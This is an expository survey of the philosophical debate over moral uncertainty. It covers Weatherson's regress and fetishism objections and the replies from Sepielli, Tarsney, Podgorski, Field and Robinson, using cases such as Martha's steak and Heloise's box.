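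Sepielli explains this by returning to conscious uncertainty. He wouldn't bet his life on what the strings of a guitar are, but he feels no doubt when he plays, so he can just play an A7 chord. On a banjo he feels unsure, so he can only try to play the chord. People need a rule only for doubts they feel, so the regress ends when they stop feeling doubt. To the objection that this depends on an accident of human psychology, Sepielli answers that the feeling must run out somewhere, even if the point where it does is an accident.

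Sepielli is dissatisfied with the solution for a different reason. Suppose a doctor is unsure whether a child may safely take a certain medicine. She might write the prescription despite her doubts. Or she might take a gulp of coffee, or hear "Eye of the Tiger" on the hospital radio, feel a rush of confidence, and then write it. Sepielli doubts that the child's parents would find the second case more comforting. He concludes that the fading of felt doubt solves only the psychological problem of how people can act without leaping, and leaves unsolved the normative problem of how to deal with moral risk without being reckless.

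Sepielli has therefore answered part of Weatherson's challenge. The guitar example refutes the charge that a rule for moral uncertainty can never guide anyone, because people do stop doubting and act. Even the woman in Weatherson's example eventually picks a rule and follows it. But Weatherson also asked by what standard others should judge her choice, and she could stop doubting and still have picked the wrong rule.

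Sepielli thinks that rules for moral uncertainty are still worth having because they lead to better leaps. Leaps are not random. The doctor may have no norm that favours prescribing the medicine over treating the child without it, but she is certain that she shouldn't give the child turpentine. On Sepielli's account, someone who leaps takes a plausible rule for granted and acts on it without considering the alternatives. Once she considers them, it would be arbitrary to act as though only one could be right, and she does better to act on a higher-order rule that gives some weight to each. She should also examine the alternatives, for much the same reason that people should gather evidence before a decision. Sepielli cites a 1967 paper in which the statistician I. J. Good showed that more evidence almost always has some value for the person deciding.

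The woman in Weatherson's example has followed this advice up to a point, since her rule takes both Lockhart and Sepielli into account. Sepielli could object that it does so badly, because C is only slightly more likely than D to be permissible and has a much lower expected value. But he would need a rule for combining the two considerations, and she might doubt that rule too.

In his survey, Sepielli concedes that someone could feel doubt at every order and have to act without guidance. He replies that the rules at higher and higher orders will probably come to recommend the same act, and that even if they don't, they may agree in ruling some acts out. A person can then be sure what to do, or at least what not to do, without being sure of any rule. But such agreement makes it easier to act without making the act right. The woman, for example, would rule out A whichever of these rules she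 used, even though she ought to have done A.

His second reply is that rules for factual uncertainty lead to the same regress. People who think humanity should pay for a device to deflect an improbable asteroid rely on some rule about risk, and they could doubt that rule too. If guidance requires a rule that nobody can doubt, Carla has no guidance about her unmarked bottle. This is a good answer to anyone who accepts rules for factual risk because they guide action but rejects rules for moral risk because they don't. It has less force against Weatherson, who never promised a standard that would guide everyone who doubted it.

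Sepielli also points out that the regress need not be a problem for people who want a rule only for assigning blame. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero, for example, holds that a person is to blame for killing something that might have moral status, a principle he calls "Don't Know, Don't Kill". That principle could determine whether a killer is to blame even if the killer had never accepted it.

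### Tarsney's middle position

Christian Tarsney, in *Metanormative Regress* (2024), agrees with Weatherson that some standard must apply to people whatever they think of it. But he denies that the standard has to be morality itself.

Tarsney's version of the regress concerns an ideal reasoner who can follow any argument instantly but has no special insight into which moral principles are true. Suppose that no norm applies to her while she has any doubt about what it permits, unless a higher norm that she accepts takes that doubt into account. Given how hard these questions are, she should be at least slightly unsure at every level whether any particular act is permissible. Then no norm would ever apply to her, and she could never act rationally. Tarsney finds this absurd and concludes that at least one norm applies to people regardless of what they believe about it.

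Tarsney doesn't think either of Sepielli's ways out of the regress succeeds. The appeal to felt doubt implies that nobody ever fully meets the demands of rationality. He can believe this of human beings, who have limited time to think, but not of an ideal reasoner. Trammell proved in 2021 that the orders converge under strong assumptions. One is that every rule is a compromise, so that the value it gives an act falls strictly between the highest and lowest values at the order below. The range of possible values then narrows with each step. But some well-known rules aren't compromises, such as the rule of following the most probable moral theory, which adopts that theory's verdicts.

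Tarsney also has a simpler argument, which he thinks is closer to what Weatherson had in mind. People can be wrong about what is rational. Suppose an act is rationally required of someone only if she is at least 50 per cent confident that it is. If she knows this, and is 47 per cent confident that the act is required, she can infer that it certainly isn't. This is plainly bad reasoning, and it resembles the problem Weatherson found in the simplest version of the "Might" Argument.

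Tarsney thinks the enkratic principle applies to everyone. Under this principle, people should act in line with their beliefs about what they have objective reason to do. He takes this to mean that people who are unsure about their reasons should maximise expected value, though he says a different rule about risk would serve his argument equally well. On this view, the woman in Weatherson's example is rationally required to choose D, despite her doubts about the rule. Tarsney therefore agrees with Sepielli that moral doubt affects what people ought to do, and with Weatherson that a standard can apply to people who reject it.

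Weatherson might ask why doubts about morality should count if doubts about rationality don't. Tarsney answers that being rational means responding well to one's beliefs about objective reasons. Martha's suspicion that eating meat is wrong is such a belief. Solomon's opinion of hedging is instead a belief about rationality, and a person can think an act is rationally required without thinking she has any objective reason to do it.

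Tarsney's strongest argument against stopping at morality comes from an example by Abelard Podgorski. Someone gives equal probability to two moral theories, one of which is true, and must choose between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. According to the first theory, the first outcome is worth 1 and the second −2. According to the second theory, these values are reversed. The gamble's expected value is (.5 × 1) + (.5 × −2) = −.5 on either theory, so someone who had to follow the true theory and her factual probabilities would have to choose the safe option. But if she also knows that the first outcome will occur if the first theory is true, and the second outcome if the second theory is true, then she knows the gamble is certain to be worth 1. Weatherson's kind of externalism seems to require the safe option even though she knows it is worse, while Tarsney's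 principle recommends the gamble.

The link between moral truth and the result of a gamble is strange but coherent, since someone who knew the moral truth could have fixed the outcome to match. An externalist might respond by using each outcome's probability *given* the true theory, which would also favour the gamble. What a person ought to do would then depend partly on how she thinks the moral truth is connected to the facts. This would be a smaller concession than letting Martha's doubts count.

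Tarsney's principle doesn't provide the guidance that Sepielli first asked for. If the woman in Weatherson's example feels torn about whether to maximise expected value, she can't act on that rule, even if rationality requires her to choose D. Tarsney can tell people who want to know which choice would be rational, but the woman may still have to take a leap of faith.

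## Is it a bad motive to avoid an act because it might be wrong?

Most of Weatherson's 2014 paper is about motives, and the regress takes up only a page or two. Weatherson asks what could lead Martha to turn down a steak that she thinks is almost certainly permissible to eat. He argues that it would have to be an unattractive kind of concern with morality.

Weatherson comes to this question through the "Might" Argument, which needs a premise to get from the chance that eating the steak is wrong to the conclusion that Martha should not eat it. The simplest candidate makes its believers incoherent. He shows that the same fault affects any principle of the form "if one option might be X and another is definitely not X, it is Y to choose the first" when X and Y are the same. People who accept such a principle and know their own state of mind can't remain unsure whether the risky option is X.

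Sepielli avoids this problem because Martha is unsure what is objectively right, while his verdict is about what she subjectively ought to do. Weatherson suspects that principles that avoid the problem this way get their appeal from the incoherent one. Instead of testing them one by one, he offers an alternative to the comparison between Martha and Carla.

### Bob and Bruce

Weatherson draws a comparison with people who risk their own welfare. Ricky is baking a cake for himself and, like Carla, reaches for a bottle that probably holds sweetener but might hold arsenic. Using it would be irrational.

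Bob is walking home and could stop at an art gallery. A colleague, inspired by the philosopher G. E. Moore, has argued that only personal love and the appreciation of beauty make a life go well. Bob is pretty sure this is wrong, but he respects the colleague too much to be certain. Visual art doesn't move him, and he has already learned what he can from it. He would lose almost nothing by visiting, but he goes straight home.

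Bruce would enjoy the gallery, though not as much as his usual evening of video games with friends. He worries a little that John Stuart Mill was right to rank "higher" pleasures above "lower" ones, and he plays the games anyway. Weatherson stipulates that both men are right about welfare, which in the example consists of health, happiness and friendship. He thinks they both act rationally, and that Martha and Agnes are more like them than like Carla:

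| | Unsure about the facts | Unsure about what has value |
|---|---|---|
| Own welfare at stake | Ricky | Bob, Bruce |
| Morality at stake | Carla | Martha, Agnes |

One could make a "Might" Argument for Bob too. Visiting the gallery might add a lot to his welfare, skipping it gains him almost nothing, and it is irrational to risk one's welfare for nothing. Weatherson replies that the last premise can mean two things. It may mean that Bob shouldn't risk his health, happiness or friendships for nothing, which is true, but skipping the gallery doesn't endanger any of them. Or it may mean that he shouldn't risk anything that might *turn out* to be part of his welfare, which Weatherson thinks is false.

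Weatherson concludes that Bruce would go to the gallery only if he cared about his own welfare as such, apart from the things that make it up. Martha is in a similar position. She doesn't value the cow's interests above her dinner, and in the example she doesn't have to, so she could turn down the steak only out of concern for morality as such.

Michael Smith called this kind of motive a fetish in 1994. "Wanting to do what is right" can mean wanting to do the things that are in fact right, such as keeping promises or helping one's children, for their own sake (wanting the right *de re*). It can also mean wanting to do whatever turns out to be right (wanting it *de dicto*). Smith thought that good people care directly about honesty, justice and the people around them, and that it is a vice to care only about doing right *de dicto*. In Weatherson's example, someone dives into a river to save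 a drowning child because the child needs saving, without also thinking that it is the right thing to do.

An example from D. Moller seems to favour caution. Frank, the dean of a medical school, must choose between two research plans, one of which involves slightly less paperwork. All ten members of his ethics committee think the other plan is permissible, but four think the easier one would be a moral catastrophe. It seems very bad for Frank to choose the easier plan. Weatherson agrees, but thinks moral risk is not the reason. The four may know something about the plan's effects that Frank doesn't, in which case he is taking a factual risk. If he does know its effects, and knows that intelligent people find them appalling, choosing it to save a little paperwork shows poor character.

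Weatherson isolates the moral risk by imagining that everyone knows exactly what both plans involve. The easier plan passes every moral test except Kant's categorical imperative, and the four are convinced Kantians. He thinks their confidence in Kant shouldn't matter to Frank at all. This is his best example, because it leaves only a dispute between theories. But it also removes most of what makes moral doubt feel urgent, since nobody on the committee can name anyone the plan would harm or wrong in a way the others have overlooked.

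Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, makes a similar complaint about Bob. Few readers believe that looking joylessly at paintings improves a life, so they find it hard to imagine that Bob has a serious reason to hedge. Tarsney suggests a more realistic doubt. Psychologists distinguish how good people feel from moment to moment from how satisfied they are with their lives. Someone might believe that only the feelings matter but still give some weight to satisfaction. Tarsney thinks she could reasonably choose, now and then, a slightly less pleasant experience that she would look back on more fondly, and nothing about her seems perverse. Weatherson could answer that most people already care directly about life satisfaction, so she needn't be thinking about "welfare as such". But if so, perhaps Martha needn't be thinking about morality as such either, which is where Sepielli's reply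 begins.

### Must Martha care about morality as such?

In *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation*, Sepielli argues that Martha can be motivated by concern for the cow. If she is 50 per cent confident that there are moral reasons not to make animals suffer, she may have some desire to avoid making them suffer, though a weaker one than if she were certain. How much weaker would depend partly on her attitude to risk. Weatherson says that she doesn't value the cow's interests, but Sepielli thinks this sounds decisive only because it treats valuing as all or nothing. She may value those interests to some degree and act on that, just as a person who doesn't quite believe that a shop is open may still drive there.

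If someone asked Martha why she had ordered the tofu, she would probably say that eating meat might be very wrong. Sepielli doesn't think this reveals her motive. Saying "because of the cow" would suggest that she was sure the cow's interests mattered, so she mentions the doubt to avoid misleading people. He also notes that Smith, who first made the charge of fetishism, did not apply it here. In a 2002 paper, Smith held that how strongly a moral judgement moves a rational person depends on both the importance it gives an act and her confidence in the judgement.

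Weatherson's best answer is the case of Annie, whose regard for her brother survived a slight doubt about his innocence. If how much people value something need not match their confidence, then a slight suspicion that cows matter need not make Martha care about them even slightly. She may therefore lack the concern Sepielli describes, but the case doesn't rule out her having it, and if she can have it, she can avoid the steak without fetishism.

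Weatherson might still ask where a person would get such a concern if she doesn't already have it. Tarsney borrows an answer from the philosopher Jamie Dreier, who says that a good person wants to learn to care about the things that matter, and to care about them for their own sake. If she begins to suspect that animal suffering matters, she tries to develop some concern for animals. Once she has that concern, she no longer needs the thought that it is morally required. Tarsney argues that Weatherson needs something like this too. Anyone who believes that good people care about what really matters, and that animal suffering might matter, would be strangely complacent if she had no wish to care about it. But her wish is still to care about whatever turns out to matter, so Dreier's proposal makes the motive that Weatherson dislikes less prominent without removing it.

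Sepielli also suggests that Martha could be moved by moral concerns more specific than rightness. Weatherson had already accepted that people may avoid an act because it might be cowardly or a form of free-riding. He also allowed, for the sake of argument, that they may avoid an act because it might violate the categorical imperative. He objected only to treating wrongness as a further reason. He added that these more specific reasons are often weak. Perhaps it is cowardly to eat meat while leaving the killing to others, but this would be a minor vice, if it is one at all.

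Sepielli replies that Weatherson has narrowed the discussion from specific moral concerns to virtues and vices. Martha might want to avoid seriously wronging another creature or doing something tantamount to murder, and these are not minor matters. Sepielli says he had such motives when he first became convinced that moral risk matters. Some of these concerns can never be outweighed. For example, he follows Judith Jarvis Thomson in defining *violating* a right as infringing it wrongly, so nothing could justify violating one.

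Weatherson could object that "violating a right" is just another name for doing wrong. But Sepielli points out that calling an act cowardly also implies a reason against it. If a concern is fetishistic whenever it implies something about reasons or wrongness, Weatherson has to withdraw his concession about cowardice. Weatherson had already conceded in 2014 that he had no general objection to arguments from the risk of particular vices, and that he had stopped trying to answer Alexander Guerrero's case for vegetarianism, which could be read as such an argument. His complaint therefore applies only to people who have nothing more specific in mind than the chance of doing wrong.

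### Would it be a bad motive?

Even if moral caution requires caring about rightness as such, Sepielli doesn't think this is a vice in someone who does so only when she is unsure. Smith criticised people who *never* care directly about anything else. Someone might help a friend for the friend's sake when it is clear what to do, and think about what is right only when it is unclear. Sepielli finds this an attractive way to be.

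Weatherson had considered a similar objection, that rightness could be one of a person's concerns without being the only one. He answered that her other concerns might then outweigh it, in which case the "Might" Argument would fail. But the argument is about what she should do, and does not mention her motives. Sepielli offers a better answer on Weatherson's behalf. Her other motives may stop her from doing what she judges she ought to do, which would make her irrational by her own standards. This might be a problem for someone whose motives compete while she is in doubt, but Sepielli was describing a person who cares only about rightness when she is in doubt and about other things the rest of the time.

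Weatherson also holds a stronger view, that rightness as such shouldn't motivate people at all. He admits that this is hard to square with acts of conscience, in which people make great sacrifices because they think it is right. He has to say that they are really moved by whatever makes the act right, such as freedom or justice, even if they can't say what that is. Tarsney gives the more ordinary example of someone who returns a tax refund that was too large by mistake "because it was the right thing to do", which seems admirable. If Weatherson can interpret this person's motives so charitably, it is unclear why he can't do the same for Martha when she says that eating meat might be wrong.

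Sepielli then asks what Weatherson would have him do instead. If he is consciously unsure and doesn't follow a rule for moral uncertainty, he has to take a leap of faith, and he doubts that his motives would be any better. His critics could say that it would be best not to be unsure at all. Sepielli answers that in that case the bad motive comes from the doubt, not from the rule he uses to deal with it. Weatherson might add that Martha can simply eat the steak because she likes steak. This reply is plausible for someone who is nearly sure and has stopped thinking about the question, but less so for someone who feels torn.

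Finally, Sepielli denies that a bad motive would show a moral rule to be false. Kant distinguished the moral worth of an act, which depends on its motive, from whether the act conforms to duty. For example, a man who visits his sick aunt only to stay in her will has a poor motive, but he should still visit her. Sepielli adds that if motives helped make acts right or wrong, people could reasonably refuse to do something because their motive would be bad. He thinks this would be a more twisted fetishism than the one Weatherson describes.

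A bad motive might instead be *evidence* that a rule is false. Sepielli replies that something else would then have to make the rule false, and Weatherson has not said what. The evidence would also be weak if people in doubt had bad motives whatever they did. If everyone who acted on a moral rule necessarily did so from fetishism, that would be regrettable, but it would hardly follow that all moral rules are false.

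Weatherson can fairly answer that he never inferred that a claim was false from facts about motives. He used Bruce's and Martha's motives to argue that their cases are alike, so that people would lose interest in completing the "Might" Argument. But we can infer what Martha should do from the similarity of their motives only if motives are relevant to what she should do. And even if Weatherson has shown that the analogy with Carla fails, Sepielli's main reason for wanting rules about moral uncertainty was that people need guidance, which doesn't depend on the analogy.

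### Thinking more about hard questions

Sepielli ends his paper with the intuition he considers strongest on his side, that people sometimes ought to think more about an unsettled moral question before they act. It is hard to see why they ought to do this if they should never be motivated by rightness as such.

Weatherson agreed in 2014 that moral reflection is a good practice. He explained it as an effort to organise what people already value and to reconcile those values when they conflict. Someone torn between honesty and kindness, for example, can think about the two without wanting to do whatever is right. Sepielli asks why a desire to reconcile one's values is less fetishistic than a desire to find out what is good, since neither is a direct concern for particular people.

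Sepielli's main objection is that Weatherson has explained only why people who are mistaken about morality ought in some sense to think more. Everyone agrees with that, because more thought might correct them. Sepielli claims that people ought to think more about questions like distributive justice or the ethics of war because these questions are unsettled, and that this applies even to people who happen to be right. He compares researchers who disagree about the health effects of DHA, a fatty acid. There is a sense in which only those with the wrong view need to read further, but there is also a sense in which they all do, because nobody has yet established the answer. Weatherson can't accept that everyone ought to think more about unsettled moral questions for this reason, because he denies that moral uncertainty ever affects what people ought to do in this way.

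A remark by Robinson in *Is Normative Uncertainty Irrelevant If Your Descriptive Uncertainty Depends on It?* suggests a partial answer. Even on a view like Weatherson's, a person's moral doubt is a fact about her, and it can make an ethics book more useful to her because the book may lead her to choose better. This would give many doubters a reason to read. But Martha is already right about meat, so more reading would do little to improve her choice of dinner and might mislead her. Sepielli's intuition is that she still has a reason to keep thinking, and Weatherson has no obvious way to explain that reason.

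### Are moral and factual uncertainty alike?

Weatherson does not appear to have published a reply to Sepielli's 2016 paper, but he seems not to have dropped the charge of fetishism, since Robinson cites his 2019 book for it. According to Russell, Weatherson also uses the book to attack the general argument that moral and factual uncertainty call for similar treatment. Weatherson imagines a woman whose friend wants a mid- to late-term abortion. She can help, which may make her an accomplice to something like murder. She can report her friend, which may be a gross betrayal. Or she can do nothing and avoid both risks. If her doubts were factual, she should do nothing. Weatherson thinks that because they are moral, she should either help or report her friend, depending on which is actually right.

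Tarsney reaches the opposite verdict about a similar choice. A newly elected world dictator is evenly split between the view that only pleasure matters and the view that only human excellence does. One plan for society would score 100 for excellence and 0 for pleasure, another 0 and 100, and a third 95 for both. The third is not the best on either view, yet almost anyone would choose it. Tarsney admits that people may simply like the third society better. He finds the same kind of distortion in the case of Bob, so neither example is a clean test.

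Field, in *Recklessness and Uncertainty*, tries to explain why Martha seems innocent even if moral recklessness is wrong. Martha is highly confident, she has studied the question carefully, and only one dinner is at stake. People accept factual risks on similar terms. Someone who drives to an art gallery might kill a pedestrian, but few would say she should stay at home. Field compares Martha with Louise, who suspects that wishful thinking has affected her view of meat, and Nora, who is as confident as Martha but has never bothered to read about it. Both seem more reckless than Martha, as one would expect if moral doubt worked like factual doubt. Weatherson could reply that Louise and Nora are careless thinkers, and that people may be criticising them for that and not for what they eat.

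The most direct challenge to treating moral uncertainty differently from factual uncertainty comes from Podgorski's *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem*. Podgorski imagines that Heloise receives a box containing one of two creatures. She is evenly split over which creature it is, and over two moral theories that disagree about which one it would be good to release. In one case an honest angel tells her that opening the box will be very good, and in another an honest devil tells her that it will be very bad. Obviously she should open the box only in the angel's case. But her factual probabilities about the creatures are the same in both cases, so a standard that combined only these with the true moral theory would imply the same choice in both.

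Podgorski thinks Weatherson's best defence here may be the charge of fetishism. Weatherson could say that Heloise should care about what the creatures would do and ignore the bare information that opening the box is good. But Podgorski can change the example so that Heloise knows opening the devil's box would be harmful, unfair and disrespectful. Few people would call it a fetish to care about that, and Weatherson's own concessions suggest that he wouldn't either.

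Another defence is to use the probability of each creature given the true moral theory, which yields the right answer for both boxes. Podgorski objects that this standard gives the wrong answer in other cases. Suppose Huck is confident that property rights are inviolable, while his friend Tom believes, correctly in the example, that only pleasure and pain matter. Tom wants to steal a book that almost certainly contains the moral truth. He will be pleased if it confirms his view and go on a rampage if it doesn't. Given the true theory, the book will almost certainly confirm Tom's view, so by this standard Huck should help steal it. But Huck expects the theft to be wrong and to cause a lot of suffering, so it is hard to see what decent motive he could have for helping.

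Robinson offers Weatherson's side a simpler reply. Heloise knows that the angel is honest and has said that opening the box will be good. What the angel has said is an ordinary fact, and she can act on it without considering the creatures or the theories. This seems right about the boxes, but Robinson thinks that harder cases remain. Suppose someone has an urgent message for Zoe, who spends her Saturdays on whatever cause she judges worthiest. He trusts her moral judgement, so his doubts about which cause is worthiest make him unsure where to find her. His moral uncertainty then affects where he ought to go.

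Robinson lets moral doubt affect what people ought to do, as long as the best procedure for deciding doesn't involve considering that doubt. The messenger can work from the probability that Zoe is at the homeless shelter, wherever that probability came from. Robinson argues only that Weatherson's view can survive such cases if its defenders drop the claim that moral doubt never makes a difference, not that the view is true. They could still hold that Martha shouldn't follow Sepielli's advice to weigh the chance that eating the steak is wrong.
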